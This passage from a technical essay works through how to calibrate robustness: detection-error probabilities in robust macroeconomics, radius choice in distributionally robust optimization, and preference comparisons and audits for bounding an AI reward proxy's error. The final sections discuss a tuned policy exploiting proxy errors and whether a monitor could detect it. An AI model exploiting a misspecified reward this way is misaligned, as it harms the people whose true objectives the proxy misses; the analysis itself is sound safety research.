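Over T quarters, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models is normally distributed with variance w²T. Its mean is w²T/2 if the worst-case model generated the data and −w²T/2 if the approximating model did. The test errs when the logarithm has the wrong sign, which happens under either model with probability

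Φ(−|w|√T/2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The QuantEcon lecture uses 235 quarters of post-war American data, with σ = 0.005 and β = 0.995. For a detection-error probability of 10%, |w|√T/2 must be 1.28, so |w| is 0.167. Since σ/(1 − β) equals 1 here, θ is 1/0.167, or 5.98, which matches the lecture's figure. With that θ, the opponent's penalty for each nat of KL divergence equals the utility the consumer would lose from a permanent 3% fall in consumption.

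The first two columns of the table hold for any normal distribution whose mean shifts by a fixed amount. The other columns are specific to this example, in which consumption grows by 1.98% a year under the approximating model.

| Detection error | KL over the sample (nats) | Shift in the shocks, \|w\| | θ | Worst-case growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.033 | 30.3 | 1.91% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.068 | 14.6 | 1.84% |
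| 20% | 1.4 | 0.110 | 9.1 | 1.76% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.167 | 6.0 | 1.65% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 0.215 | 4.7 | 1.55% |
| 1% | 10.8 | 0.304 | 3.3 | 1.37% |

The second column is w²T/2, which equals twice the square of Φ⁻¹(error). The forecaster in the first section, whose model was 2 nats from the truth after a hundred observations, would have a detection error of 16%.

Lowering annual growth by a third of a percentage point leaves consumption about 18% lower after 235 quarters. QuantEcon calculates that at the 10% level, under multiplier preferences, the consumer's doubts about the model are as bad for the consumer as losing 8.7% of consumption. Ordinary fluctuations, with the model known to be right, are as bad as losing 0.25%. So a distortion that a statistician would miss one time in ten does about 35 times as much harm as the risk that the model already describes.

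### A bound for harder models

Most models don't have such a simple formula, and simulating them can be slow. Anderson and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error that is easier to compute. Let L be the likelihood of a sample under the worst-case model divided by its likelihood under the approximating one. The average error is exactly

½ · E[min(L, 1)],

with the expectation taken under the approximating model. When L is above 1, the test wrongly rejects the approximating model, which contributes 1. When L is below 1, the test picks the approximating model, and the factor L converts the probability of that sample into its probability under the worst-case model.

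For any a between 0 and 1, min(L, 1) is at most Lᵃ, so the error is at most ½ · E[Lᵃ]. With a constant shift w over N periods, a = ½ gives the tightest limit:

average error ≤ ½ · exp(−w²N/8).

If K is the KL divergence over the whole sample, this is ½ · exp(−K/4).

The limit is loose. For a shift of 0.18 over 200 quarters, Anderson and colleagues report a limit of 0.222 and an actual error of 0.102. In a model of household saving, where the distortion has the same average size but varies with the state of the economy, they report a limit of 0.171 and a simulated error of 0.072. The limit tracks the true error well enough to rank distortions, but using it as the error makes the ambiguity set too large. A limit of 10% allows 6.4 nats, almost twice the 3.3 nats that correspond to an actual error of 10%. At 6.4 nats, the test would confuse the models only 3.6% of the time.

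### Setting the radius before the problem

In the usual procedure, the worst-case model depends on the decision, so the decision maker must solve the decision problem before computing a detection error. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to this order. They also object that the literature motivates robustness with a fixed radius and then makes a "subtle switch" to a fixed θ. They would first decide how much to doubt the model, then apply the same ambiguity set to every decision.

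Their rule takes three inputs. The first is the chance of rejecting the approximating model when it is right, and the second is the chance of keeping it when the alternative is right. Here the decision maker chooses the two error rates separately instead of averaging them. The third is T, the number of future years over which the decision maker expects the economy's basic structure to hold. The limit on the shift at any moment is

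[Φ⁻¹(1 − second error) − Φ⁻¹(first error)]/√T.

With error rates of 5% and 20%, which they describe as typical in statistics, the numerator is about 2.5 and the largest KL divergence over the horizon is about 3.1 nats. A test between a model at that limit and the approximating model, with both errors weighted equally, would give the wrong answer about 11% of the time, so their convention is close to the 10% level.

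They prove that the test's power (its chance of detecting the alternative when the alternative is true) never exceeds 80% for any distortion within the limit, even one that reacts to past events. The limit applies at every moment, which also keeps a plan made today consistent with later decisions.

The same set has a very different radius when measured by other divergences. Balter and Pelsser find that the largest χ² divergence in it is 468, because for normal distributions χ² is exp(2K) − 1, where K is the KL divergence in nats. A radius set in nats therefore can't be reused directly with χ².

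They illustrate the rule with an investor who can hold shares or cash. Shares return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16%, the investor has a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, and T is 100 years.

| Return on cash | Shares, no doubts | Shares, with the limit | Equivalent penalty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52.1% | 0.4% | 372 |
| 2% | 78.1% | 26.5% | 5.9 |

In their notation, a higher penalty coefficient means more doubt. The investor has the same doubts in both rows, even though the coefficient is over 60 times higher in the first. If T is 200 years, the investor puts 15.6% in shares in the first market and 41.6% in the second.

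Balter and Pelsser make T a future horizon. They argue that the decision maker has already used the historical data to build the approximating model, and that those data can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. The disadvantage is that T becomes a guess about when the economy's structure will next change, rather than the length of the historical record, which is easy to count.

### What the choice of level decides

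The usual test case for these methods is the equity premium puzzle. In QuantEcon's data, shares beat a safe asset by an average of about 2% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 7.7%, a ratio of 0.25. If consumers trust the model and consumption follows a random walk, explaining that ratio requires a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds such high values in people's insurance policies or investment portfolios. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent answered that the coefficient mostly reflects doubt about the model, and they used detection-error probabilities to judge whether that much doubt is reasonable.

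The answer depends heavily on the detection error chosen. With the lecture's parameters, an error of 20% explains about 45% of the ratio, 10% explains about 68%, and 5% explains about 87%. Explaining all of it takes an error of about 3%. So an economist who prefers 20% and one who prefers 5% will disagree about whether doubt explains most of the puzzle. Statistical theory won't settle the disagreement, because it gives no threshold below which an error is too small to worry about.

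Anderson and colleagues claim only that plausible levels explain a substantial part of the premium. They defend the method more broadly by comparing it with rational expectations, the usual assumption in economics, under which people in a model know the true probabilities as if they had seen an infinite history. Assuming they have seen only the history actually available is an improvement, even if the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has intuitions about a θ of 6, so it is also easier to argue about a detection error of, say, 10%, which a statistician can explain.

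### Recalibrating for each model and sample

θ has to be recalibrated for each problem. Suppose consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock, closing 2% of the remaining gap each quarter. A shock then has only a fifth of the effect on lifetime utility that it has in the random walk, so the opponent has less reason to distort it. A 10% detection-error probability requires θ = 1.2 instead of 6. If the economist kept θ at 6, the detection-error probability would be 40%, and the consumer would be guarding against a distortion only about a twenty-fifth as large, measured in nats.

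Anderson and colleagues argue that θ should change with the environment because it measures doubt about a model, which should depend on how easily the data could expose a mistake. A taste for risk would stay the same in every environment. QuantEcon's two consumption models support this argument. Explaining the equity premium requires very different risk-aversion coefficients in the two models, but nearly the same detection-error probability.

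The detection error also depends on the length of the record. At θ = 6, the random-walk error is 20% with 100 quarters of data, 10% with 235 and 0.5% with 940. Keeping it at 10% while quadrupling the data means doubling θ. The radius for the whole sample stays at 3.3 nats, so the allowance per quarter shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the record. This is sensible if every quarter is equally informative. If the economy's structure changed halfway through, the earlier data are less informative, and the calculation makes the decision maker overconfident.

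### Harmful distortions and detectable ones

The method assumes that the models which belong in the set are those that are hard to tell apart from the approximating model. This doesn't measure how much harm a distortion does. Dennis and colleagues calibrated their central bank to the same 20% detection-error probability under two assumptions about timing. If the bank set interest rates after seeing the current shocks, θ was 33.3 and its worst-case loss was 56% higher than for a bank that trusts the model. If it set rates before seeing them, θ was 20.9 and the loss was only 21% higher. When the approximating model was correct, and the caution therefore unnecessary, the losses rose by 49% and 2.1% respectively.

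Dennis concludes from one example that detection errors can mask important differences in behaviour. In 2003 Hansen and Sargent published a method for working out how an economy behaves when its central bank guards against errors in its model but the model is right. Dennis showed that the method was generally invalid, and they revised their formulation. At a detection error of 10%, the faulty method and his corrected version gave very different results. After a shock to prices, inflation fell below its starting level in the corrected version but never did in the faulty one. Both had the same detection error because it depends only on the shocks, and the faulty method instead changed how the central bank's past promises affected the economy.

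Outside the normal case, the conversion between nats and detection errors can fail in both directions. Suppose consumption follows the random walk, except that it halves once every 1,000 quarters on average. This lowers average log growth by 0.07 percentage points a quarter, close to the 0.08 points of the worst case at the 10% level. A sample of 235 quarters has a 79% chance of containing no such crash, and a statistician would then choose the plain random walk. The detection-error probability is therefore about 40%, high enough for the alternative to belong in the set. But a halving of consumption is practically impossible under the approximating model, so the alternative is more than 2,000 nats away and a radius of 3.3 nats excludes it.

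The normal formula can also be wrong in the other direction. A model that keeps only the worst 3.75% of the histories the approximating model allows, in their original proportions, is also 3.3 nats away, but the test would choose the wrong model only 1.9% of the time. A set calibrated to a 10% detection error under the normal formula would therefore contain a model that the data could easily rule out. Designers who expect rare disasters should simulate the detection error directly and check which disasters the approximating model already allows.

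### How simple the test is

Anderson and colleagues accept that the test is too simple in several ways. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, counts both mistakes as equally bad and forces a decision after a fixed amount of data. They cite work that extends the theory to several models and to decision makers who can wait for more evidence. They defend the simple version as a way to put limits on a reasonable taste for robustness.

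Anderson and colleagues argue that learning which model is right takes too long to help a decision maker who discounts the future. In the random-walk example, cutting the detection error from 10% to 1% would take 774 quarters of data instead of 235, or another 135 years. By then, a unit of utility counts for only 7% of what it does today. The consumer can't get data any faster, because the economy produces only one observation a quarter, but a designer who doubts a proxy can pay for more reviews.

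## How distributionally robust optimization picks its radius

Operations researchers use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which considers every distribution within a set distance, or radius, of the observed data's distribution. It chooses the decision whose worst average result across those distributions is best. Herbert Scarf used an early version in 1958, when he asked how many papers a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order. A business can have thousands of sales records, far more data than the one observation an economy produces each quarter, and operations researchers have worked out several ways to set the radius from a sample that large.

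*Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) places DRO between two older methods. If the set of distributions contains only the true one, DRO becomes ordinary stochastic optimization. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, DRO becomes robust optimization, which plans for the worst outcome, however unlikely.

Simply trusting the data leads to a problem called the optimizer's curse. The decision that looks best in a sample usually looks best partly by luck, so it does worse on new data than in the sample.

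Suppose a purchasing agent buys goods for resale and must choose a quantity of x truckloads. Its records of n past sales show an average profit of 1 point per truckload with a standard deviation of 2, and handling costs x²/2. If the agent trusts the records, it buys one truckload. Now put a ball of radius ρ nats around the records and treat profits as roughly normal. The worst distribution in the ball lowers the average profit per truckload by 2√(2ρ), so the agent buys

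x = 1 − 2√(2ρ)

truckloads, or none if this is negative. At ρ = 0.005 it buys 0.8.

### Covering the true distribution

The most direct approach is to make the ball a confidence region, large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Suppose there are m possible outcomes. After n independent observations, 2n times the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius is therefore

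ρ = χ²(m−1)/(2n),

where χ²(m−1) stands for the 95th percentile of that distribution. Ben-Tal and colleagues took this approach in a 2013 paper on optimization with uncertain probabilities. With ten outcomes and 1,000 observations, the radius is 16.92/2,000, or about 0.0085 nats.

If the true distribution is in the ball, the worst case is at least as bad as the truth for every possible decision. This includes a decision the agent picked after seeing the data, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

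The price is a radius that grows with the number of outcomes. A ball of radius ρ lets the average of any quantity shift by about √(2ρ) standard deviations, and the standard error of an average is 1/√n standard deviations. For n = 1,000:

| Outcomes | Radius (nats) | Largest shift in an average, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0019 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.0085 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 11.1 |

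A sample average is at least 4.1 standard errors too high in only about one in 50,000 samples. So a designer who asks for 95% confidence about the whole distribution gets near certainty about the average profit. Sorting the same profits into finer categories makes the agent even more cautious, although the data and the decision stay the same.

The approach fails when outcomes are continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, point out that a KL ball around a sample then contains the true distribution with probability zero. A continuous distribution gives no probability to any single value, while the sample puts all its probability on the n observed values, so the KL divergence between them is infinite.

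### Wasserstein balls

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the Wasserstein distance instead. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Moving 10% of the probability from a profit of 2 points to a profit of 5 points takes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units of work.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart outcomes are, which KL divergence does not, and it stays finite when an outcome has never occurred. In the last section, a model in which consumption halves once every 1,000 quarters was more than 2,000 nats from a model without crashes. Its Wasserstein distance from the same model is 0.0007 in log consumption, the same as for a model that lowers growth by 0.07 percentage points in every quarter. A designer who fears rare disasters absent from the data can therefore include them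 in a Wasserstein ball of modest size.

Many Wasserstein problems also have a simple solution. If the cost is a convex function of the outcome and outcomes can take any value, the worst average cost within a distance ε is

sample average + κ · ε,

where κ is the steepness of the cost, the most it can change per unit of movement in the outcome. The purchasing agent's profit changes by x points when profit per truckload changes by one, so κ = x and the agent buys 1 − ε truckloads.

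The formula also shows that the radius sometimes doesn't affect the decision. A newsvendor's cost has the same steepness in demand whatever quantity he orders, so every order gets the same penalty. The robust order therefore equals the ordinary one at any radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note, and the radius changes only the guaranteed value.

A Wasserstein ball can cover a continuous distribution, but in high dimensions it takes a lot of data. If the data have light tails and involve d uncertain quantities, with d above 2, the radius for confidence 1 − β is

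ε = [ln(c₁/β)/(c₂N)]^(1/d)

once the number of observations, N, is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice. The known constants are too cautious, and the formula does not depend on the particular data in the sample. Also, the worst-case value can be a valid bound even when the true distribution lies outside the ball.

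### Guaranteeing the value alone

That last point leads to a much smaller radius. Coverage requires all m − 1 free probabilities to be close to the truth at once, but the agent only needs a bound on one number, the average result of its decision. Errors that don't change this average don't matter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) describes a ball as requiring the estimate to be accurate in every direction. It replaces the ball with a set that limits the distribution only in the direction that raises the cost of a candidate decision, and in its experiments this gave less cautious decisions with the same guarantee.

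One can also keep the ball and shrink it. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, considers all the ways of giving the n observations unequal weights wᵢ that satisfy

−2 Σᵢ ln(n · wᵢ) ≤ χ²(1).

For a given decision, the lowest and highest weighted averages form a confidence interval for its true average result. This follows from empirical likelihood, Art Owen's method, which tests a proposed average by measuring how unevenly the data must be weighted to reproduce it. Dividing the condition on the weights by 2n turns it into a KL ball of radius χ²(1)/(2n). For n = 1,000, the radius is 3.84/2,000 ≈ 0.0019 nats, less than a quarter of the coverage radius for ten outcomes.

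The radius no longer depends on the number of outcomes, because only one average has to be right. The ball lets that average shift by up to √3.84, or 1.96, standard errors, which gives the usual 95% confidence interval. The true distribution is probably outside the ball. With ten outcomes, it is typically about 0.0045 nats from the sample, but most of that distance doesn't affect the average.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) uses the same theory to get confidence intervals for the optimal value, the average result of the best available decision.

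Blanchet, Kang and Murthy developed a counterpart for Wasserstein balls. They ask only that the ball contain some distribution under which the truly best decision would be optimal, and the radius this requires shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension. To bound the purchasing agent's average profit, for example, ε only has to exceed the error in the sample average, so 1.96 · 2/√N is enough. With 1,000 records that is 0.124, and the agent buys 0.88 truckloads, the same as with the KL radius of 0.0019.

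The smaller radius gives up some protection against the optimizer's curse. Suppose the agent chooses among ten equally good products with unrelated profits and picks the one with the highest lower bound. Each bound is too high 2.5% of the time, but the highest of the ten is too high 22% of the time. Guarding against this takes a radius of about 0.0039, which is twice the smaller radius but less than half the coverage radius. With a continuous range of decisions, the correction depends on how independently the results of different decisions can vary, which is hard to measure.

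*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) avoids that measurement by requiring instead that the probability of underpredicting the cost of any decision fall at least as fast as exp(−rN), ignoring factors that change more slowly. When there are finitely many outcomes, the KL ball of radius r satisfies this requirement, and no other method that does so predicts a lower cost, given a mild continuity condition. The ball is also the smallest closed convex set that suffices.

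The designer can fix the radius, so that more data make a failure less likely, or fix the failure rate and let the radius shrink as data are added. A failure rate of about 5% with 1,000 observations gives r = ln 20/1,000, or 0.0030 nats, which falls between the two earlier figures. This is a rough number because it ignores slower factors that can matter at that sample size.

For continuous outcomes, Liu, Van Parys and Lam found a counterexample in which the plain KL ball fails for some decisions even though the cost is continuous. They fix this by combining KL divergence with a small amount of Wasserstein distance, and the result is again the least cautious option as that amount goes to zero. Research on such hybrids continues. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) covers both sets based on transport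 costs and divergences that incorporate those costs.

### Choosing the radius on held-out data

A designer who cares more about results than guarantees can treat the radius as a tuning parameter. She solves the problem for many radii on part of the data, evaluates each decision on the rest, and keeps the radius whose decision performed best. In k-fold cross-validation, she divides the data into k parts and repeats this procedure using each part once as the test set. She then averages the k chosen radii and solves the problem again on all the data with the averaged radius.

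Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested this on a simulated market with ten assets, in which the assets with higher average returns were also riskier. The investor minimized the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. Because the market was simulated, they could compute each portfolio's true performance, and they repeated the experiment on 200 random datasets.

With 30, 300 or 3,000 observations, the result on new data improved as the radius grew from zero to a critical value, and then got worse. Very large radii pushed the investor towards putting a tenth of the money in each asset, the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about how the assets differ. The share of simulations in which the guaranteed value held rose sharply towards 100% near the critical radius, so in this market the best-performing radius was also about the smallest one with a dependable guarantee.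 They saw this pattern in every simulation but couldn't prove it.

Choosing the radius with a single split, 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, gave portfolios that tended to beat both those optimized directly on the data and those from a rival robust method. Five-fold cross-validation improved the results slightly and made the guarantee considerably more reliable, but it took five times as much computation.

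The chosen radii shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, or by a factor of about 10 between 30 and 3,000 observations. The coverage formula would have reduced the radius by a factor of only 1.6 over the same range. A worst-case theory of the whole distribution can therefore be far from what a particular decision needs.

Performance and reliability can still require different radii. To make the guarantee hold 90% of the time, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement. They created 50 datasets, checked the guarantee for each against the observations it had left out, and chose the smallest radius for which the guarantee held in 90% of them. The resulting guarantees held noticeably more than 90% of the time.

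They also used the method to estimate the probability that a given portfolio would beat the three riskiest assets. As the data grew, the radii shrank faster than they had when the method was choosing a portfolio. They explain that the optimizer's curse is weaker when there is nothing to optimize, so the ball has to cover noise but not the bias that comes from picking the portfolio that looks best.

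### Trading average results against variance

Cross-validation usually looks for the best average. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that this misses most of what robustness offers. They use the penalty form from the last section, with the sample distribution Pₙ as the approximating model and 1/δ in place of θ, so a larger δ means more caution. Each δ again corresponds to some radius. If f(x) is the reward from a decision x and δ is small, the worst-case value is approximately

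E_Pₙ[f(x)] − (δ/2) · Var_Pₙ[f(x)].

The agent therefore behaves as if it disliked variance, because a small change in probabilities can greatly lower the average of a reward that varies widely.

The central result concerns the reward on new data. Let β be the covariance between the reward and its slope in x, let H be the curvature of the average reward (which is negative), both at the best decision, and let g = −β²/H. With n observations and a small δ,

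average(δ) ≈ average(0) + aδ/(2n) − gδ²/2,

variance(δ) ≈ variance(0) − δ · [2g − b/(2n)].

The constants a and b come from sampling error and matter little when n is large. Variance then falls in proportion to δ, while the average falls only in proportion to δ². The average is flat near its peak, so a small step away from the best decision barely lowers it, but variance is generally not flat there.

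The purchasing agent buys 1/(1 + 4δ) truckloads under this rule. If the true average profit per truckload is 1, the results are:

| δ | Truckloads | Average profit | Loss of average | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | none | none |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.497 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.0625 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 25% | 75% |

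The constant a is positive here, so a little caution raises the average profit. This is because the agent's estimate of the profit is noisy, and buying less limits the damage when the estimate is too high. With 50 records, the best δ for the average is 0.02, which raises the average profit across all possible samples from 0.460 to 0.463, a gain of less than 1%. A designer who tunes only for the average would stop there and miss a much larger cut in variance that would lower the average only slightly.

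Gotoh and colleagues therefore plot the average against the variance for a range of δ and choose a point on the curve. The true curve depends on the unknown distribution, so they estimate it with the bootstrap:

1. Draw n observations from the data with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on this new dataset for every δ on a list.
3. Compute the average and variance of each decision's reward on the original data.
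4. Repeat many times and combine the results for each δ, counting the variation between repetitions as part of the variance.

In one test they used 50 monthly returns on ten American industry portfolios, from April 1968 to June 1972, with a risk-averse investor. The estimated curve showed large cuts in variance with little loss in the average up to a δ of about 5, so they considered values from 2 to 5 reasonable. The average was highest at δ = 0, so choosing δ to maximize it would have removed the robustness altogether.

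They also built confidence regions by simulation. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to δ of 30, 31 and 33, and even a 20% level gave 23. So all the conventional levels lie in the very cautious part of the curve, and moving between them hardly changes the decision. In three later 50-month periods, up to March 1985, the portfolios from the high-confidence sets had low variance but a substantially lower average return.

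This method doesn't determine where on the curve to stop. The investor could prefer a δ above 10, and Gotoh and colleagues can only point out that the loss in average reward is growing. The bootstrap estimates how much average reward the investor loses by reducing variance, but how much to give up depends on the investor's preferences.

### What more data do to the radius

The four methods give the purchasing agent very different decisions from the same records. The third row uses the δ that is best across samples, assuming that cross-validation on average profit finds it. The last row uses δ = 0.0625, assuming that this is an acceptable trade-off.

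| Method | Radius, 50 records (nats) | Truckloads | Radius, 1,000 records (nats) | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ten outcomes | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.74 |
| Bound on the value | 0.038 | 0.45 | 0.0019 | 0.88 |
| Best average profit | 0.0007 | 0.93 | 0.000002 | 1.00 |
| Average–variance curve | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

With 50 records, the coverage radius stops the agent from trading. With 20 times as much data, the first two radii shrink by a factor of 20 and the third by a factor of about 350. A KL radius that shrinks like 1/n and a Wasserstein radius that shrinks like 1/√n let an average shift by about the same amount. In all three cases, the agent doubts only whether its sample is typical, and a large enough sample removes that doubt.

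The average–variance radius hardly changes as data accumulate, because profits still vary randomly after the agent learns their distribution. Gotoh and colleagues derive the same trade-off between average and variance for an agent with infinite data. Their method is designed for uncertainty about the distribution, but with plenty of data, δ mostly reflects aversion to variance.

None of the four methods can detect that the records come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the market weakens and the average profit per truckload falls to 0.5, with the same spread. The new distribution is 0.031 nats from the old one. A coverage ball contains it only if the agent has at most 270 records from the old market, and the smaller ball for the value contains it only if the agent has at most 61. Beyond those counts, each additional old record makes the agent more confident in a distribution that no longer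 applies. At 1,000 records, the agent that uses the value bound buys 0.88 truckloads when 0.5 would be best, and earns less than half of what it could.

Held-out data from the same past as the training data don't help. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew their test returns from the same distribution as their training returns, while Gotoh and colleagues used later years, which is a harder test. A proxy that leaves out the same cost on every order has the same problem, because scoring more orders with it only repeats the mistake.

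## What preference data and audits can say about a proxy's error

Finding the harms that a proxy leaves out requires evidence about the true objective V. This evidence usually comes from people who either pick the better of two actions or inspect a single action for harm. Statistical methods from economics and operations research can be adapted to both kinds of judgement. Unless a source is named, the calculations here are original. They use the running example, in which the proxy score U is standard normal under the base distribution γ.

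### Telling the tuned policy from the base

The easiest test compares the agent's behaviour before and after optimization. An observer sees one action and guesses whether it came from the base distribution γ or from the tuned policy, each equally likely. A q-quantilizer takes only actions from the top fraction q of γ, so the observer should guess "tuned" whenever the action belongs to that fraction. This rule is always right about the quantilizer's actions and wrong about actions from γ with probability q, so the average error is q/2, or 5% at q = 0.1. A designer who wanted the 10% that macroeconomists often use would set q = 0.2. For the KL rule the error is Φ(−1/(2λ)), which is 10% at λ = 0.39.

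These settings depend on how many actions the observer sees. With m independent actions, the observer's error for the quantilizer falls to qᵐ/2. Keeping the error at 10% over 100 actions requires a quantile size of q = 0.98 or a KL penalty of λ = 3.9, even though the proxy is the same.

A more serious problem is that the test measures how visibly the agent's behaviour has changed, while the designer wants to know how far U is from V. If the proxy is perfect, a 0.01-quantilizer is an excellent agent, yet the observer errs only 0.5% of the time. Conversely, the policy that Kwa and colleagues constructed for power-law errors takes an action that the proxy overrates by a million points once in 200,000 draws. Its average reward error is 5 points, but an observer who saw 1,000 of its actions would still guess wrong 49.8% of the time. The test suits a monitor that looks for any change in a model,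 like the one in Harris and colleagues' game, but the designer can't use it to set λ or q.

### Telling the proxy from its worst case

A test of the objectives themselves needs a link between scores and human choices. Most reward models for language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each action a score r and assumes that a rater prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

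The score difference is the logarithm of the odds (the logit) that a person chooses one response over the other, so one proxy point is one unit of log odds. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person chooses either response, while a lead of one point means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one, and a lead of three points means 95%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. This doesn't affect the KL rule, which ignores constants, but it means that comparisons alone can't measure k, the average cost that the proxy misses under γ.

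Suppose two candidate rewards disagree by δ about the gap between two evenly matched actions. One predicts that raters split 50–50, and the other predicts about 50% plus δ/4. Each comparison then provides about δ²/8 nats of evidence. With n comparisons, the normal formula from the consumption example gives a detection error of about

Φ(−δ√n/4).

At an error of 10%, the smallest disagreement that the data can expose is:

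| Comparisons | Evenly matched pairs | One action preferred 90% of the time | One preferred 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The separate error rates of 5% and 20% that Balter and Pelsser recommend also give about 0.05 for 10,000 evenly matched comparisons.

Lopsided pairs are much less informative. Raters can quickly establish that an action is bad but not how bad it is, which is a problem when the concern is avoiding disasters. They would choose an action that is 10 points worse than its rival about once in 22,000 comparisons. Distinguishing that gap from a 20-point gap would take about 35,000 comparisons of the same pair.

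A few dozen preference comparisons can usually distinguish the proxy from the worst case behind the KL penalty. At the optimum, that worst case makes every action equally valuable, so raters would be indifferent between any two. In the two-supplier problem, they would choose the new supplier half the time, whereas the proxy predicts 73%. A designer who collects 28 comparisons and believes the proxy if the new supplier wins at least 18 will be wrong about 10% of the time. In the running example, about 18 comparisons of random pairs from γ give the same error rate, and about 60 reduce it to 1%.

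None of these figures depends on λ, because the worst-case reward is flat at every λ. The economists' method of adjusting the penalty until the simulated error reaches a target therefore can't be used here, since changing λ doesn't change the error.

### Cutting the set down to what the data allow

The guarantee holds even though its worst case is implausible, because the limit λ · KL(π‖γ) applies to every error in the ambiguity set. The limit is looser than necessary for the plausible errors. The designer can tighten it by removing from the set the rewards that the comparisons have ruled out.

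With two suppliers, using preference data to reduce the KL set removes the need for a penalty. Suppose raters make 100 comparisons and choose the new supplier 73% of the time. At the 10% level, the true gap between the suppliers is at least 0.42 points. The full KL set at λ = 1 allows a zero or negative gap, in which case switching gains nothing. In the reduced set, moving every order to the new supplier gains at least 0.38 points per order over the human buyers.

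Most problems have far more actions than anyone can compare. Take 10,000 comparisons of random pairs from γ in the running example, with λ = 0.5, so that the agent gains 2 proxy points and the KL penalty allows for 1 point of error. Two kinds of error would each survive the comparisons at the 10% level:

- An error proportional to the score survives only if it is below about 6% of the score, which costs the agent 0.11 points.
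- An error confined to the top-scoring one in 12,400 base actions survives whatever its size, because 20,000 sampled actions have a 20% chance of including none of them. The exponential condition at λ = 0.5 limits this error to 4.7 points. The agent picks such actions 3.8% of the time, so the error costs 0.18 points.

Some other error could do more harm than either of these. Still, most of the 1-point allowance seems to cover errors that the comparisons would have exposed, whereas the designer needs λ for the rare errors.

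*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and proves an upper bound on the average squared error of the fitted score differences over the compared pairs. The bound falls in proportion to 1/n and grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which is hard to count for a neural network. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory of deep networks doesn't carry over directly, because a single network has to score every prompt and response.

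### Audits and the hidden-cost budget

An audit can estimate the average hidden cost, which comparisons can't. Reviewers check n actions drawn from γ for serious harm. If harm occurs with frequency p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, for samples above 30, as a reminder that a complication not yet seen in a series of operations may still happen.

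If no action can hide a cost above C, and harmless actions hide none, a clean audit limits the hidden-cost budget to

k ≤ 3C/n.

With 1,000 audited actions and a cap C of 10 points, k is at most 0.03. In the running example, if we widen the quantile until the average excess over the cutoff equals k, we get q ≈ 0.07. The table keeps C at 10.

| Actions audited, no harm found | Largest k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
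|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 2.37 |

Finding a single harmful action among the 1,000 raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so k becomes 0.047 and the best q becomes 0.10. If reviewers ignore costs below 0.05 points, the designer also has to add 0.05 to k, which raises q to about 0.15 after a clean audit.

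Without the cap C, the audit doesn't limit k. An audit of 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 10,000, and that harm adds a ten-thousandth of its size to k, however large it is. The cap has to come from knowledge of the task, such as the most money that one order can lose. Raising C from 10 to 100 has the same effect on q as auditing a tenth as many actions.

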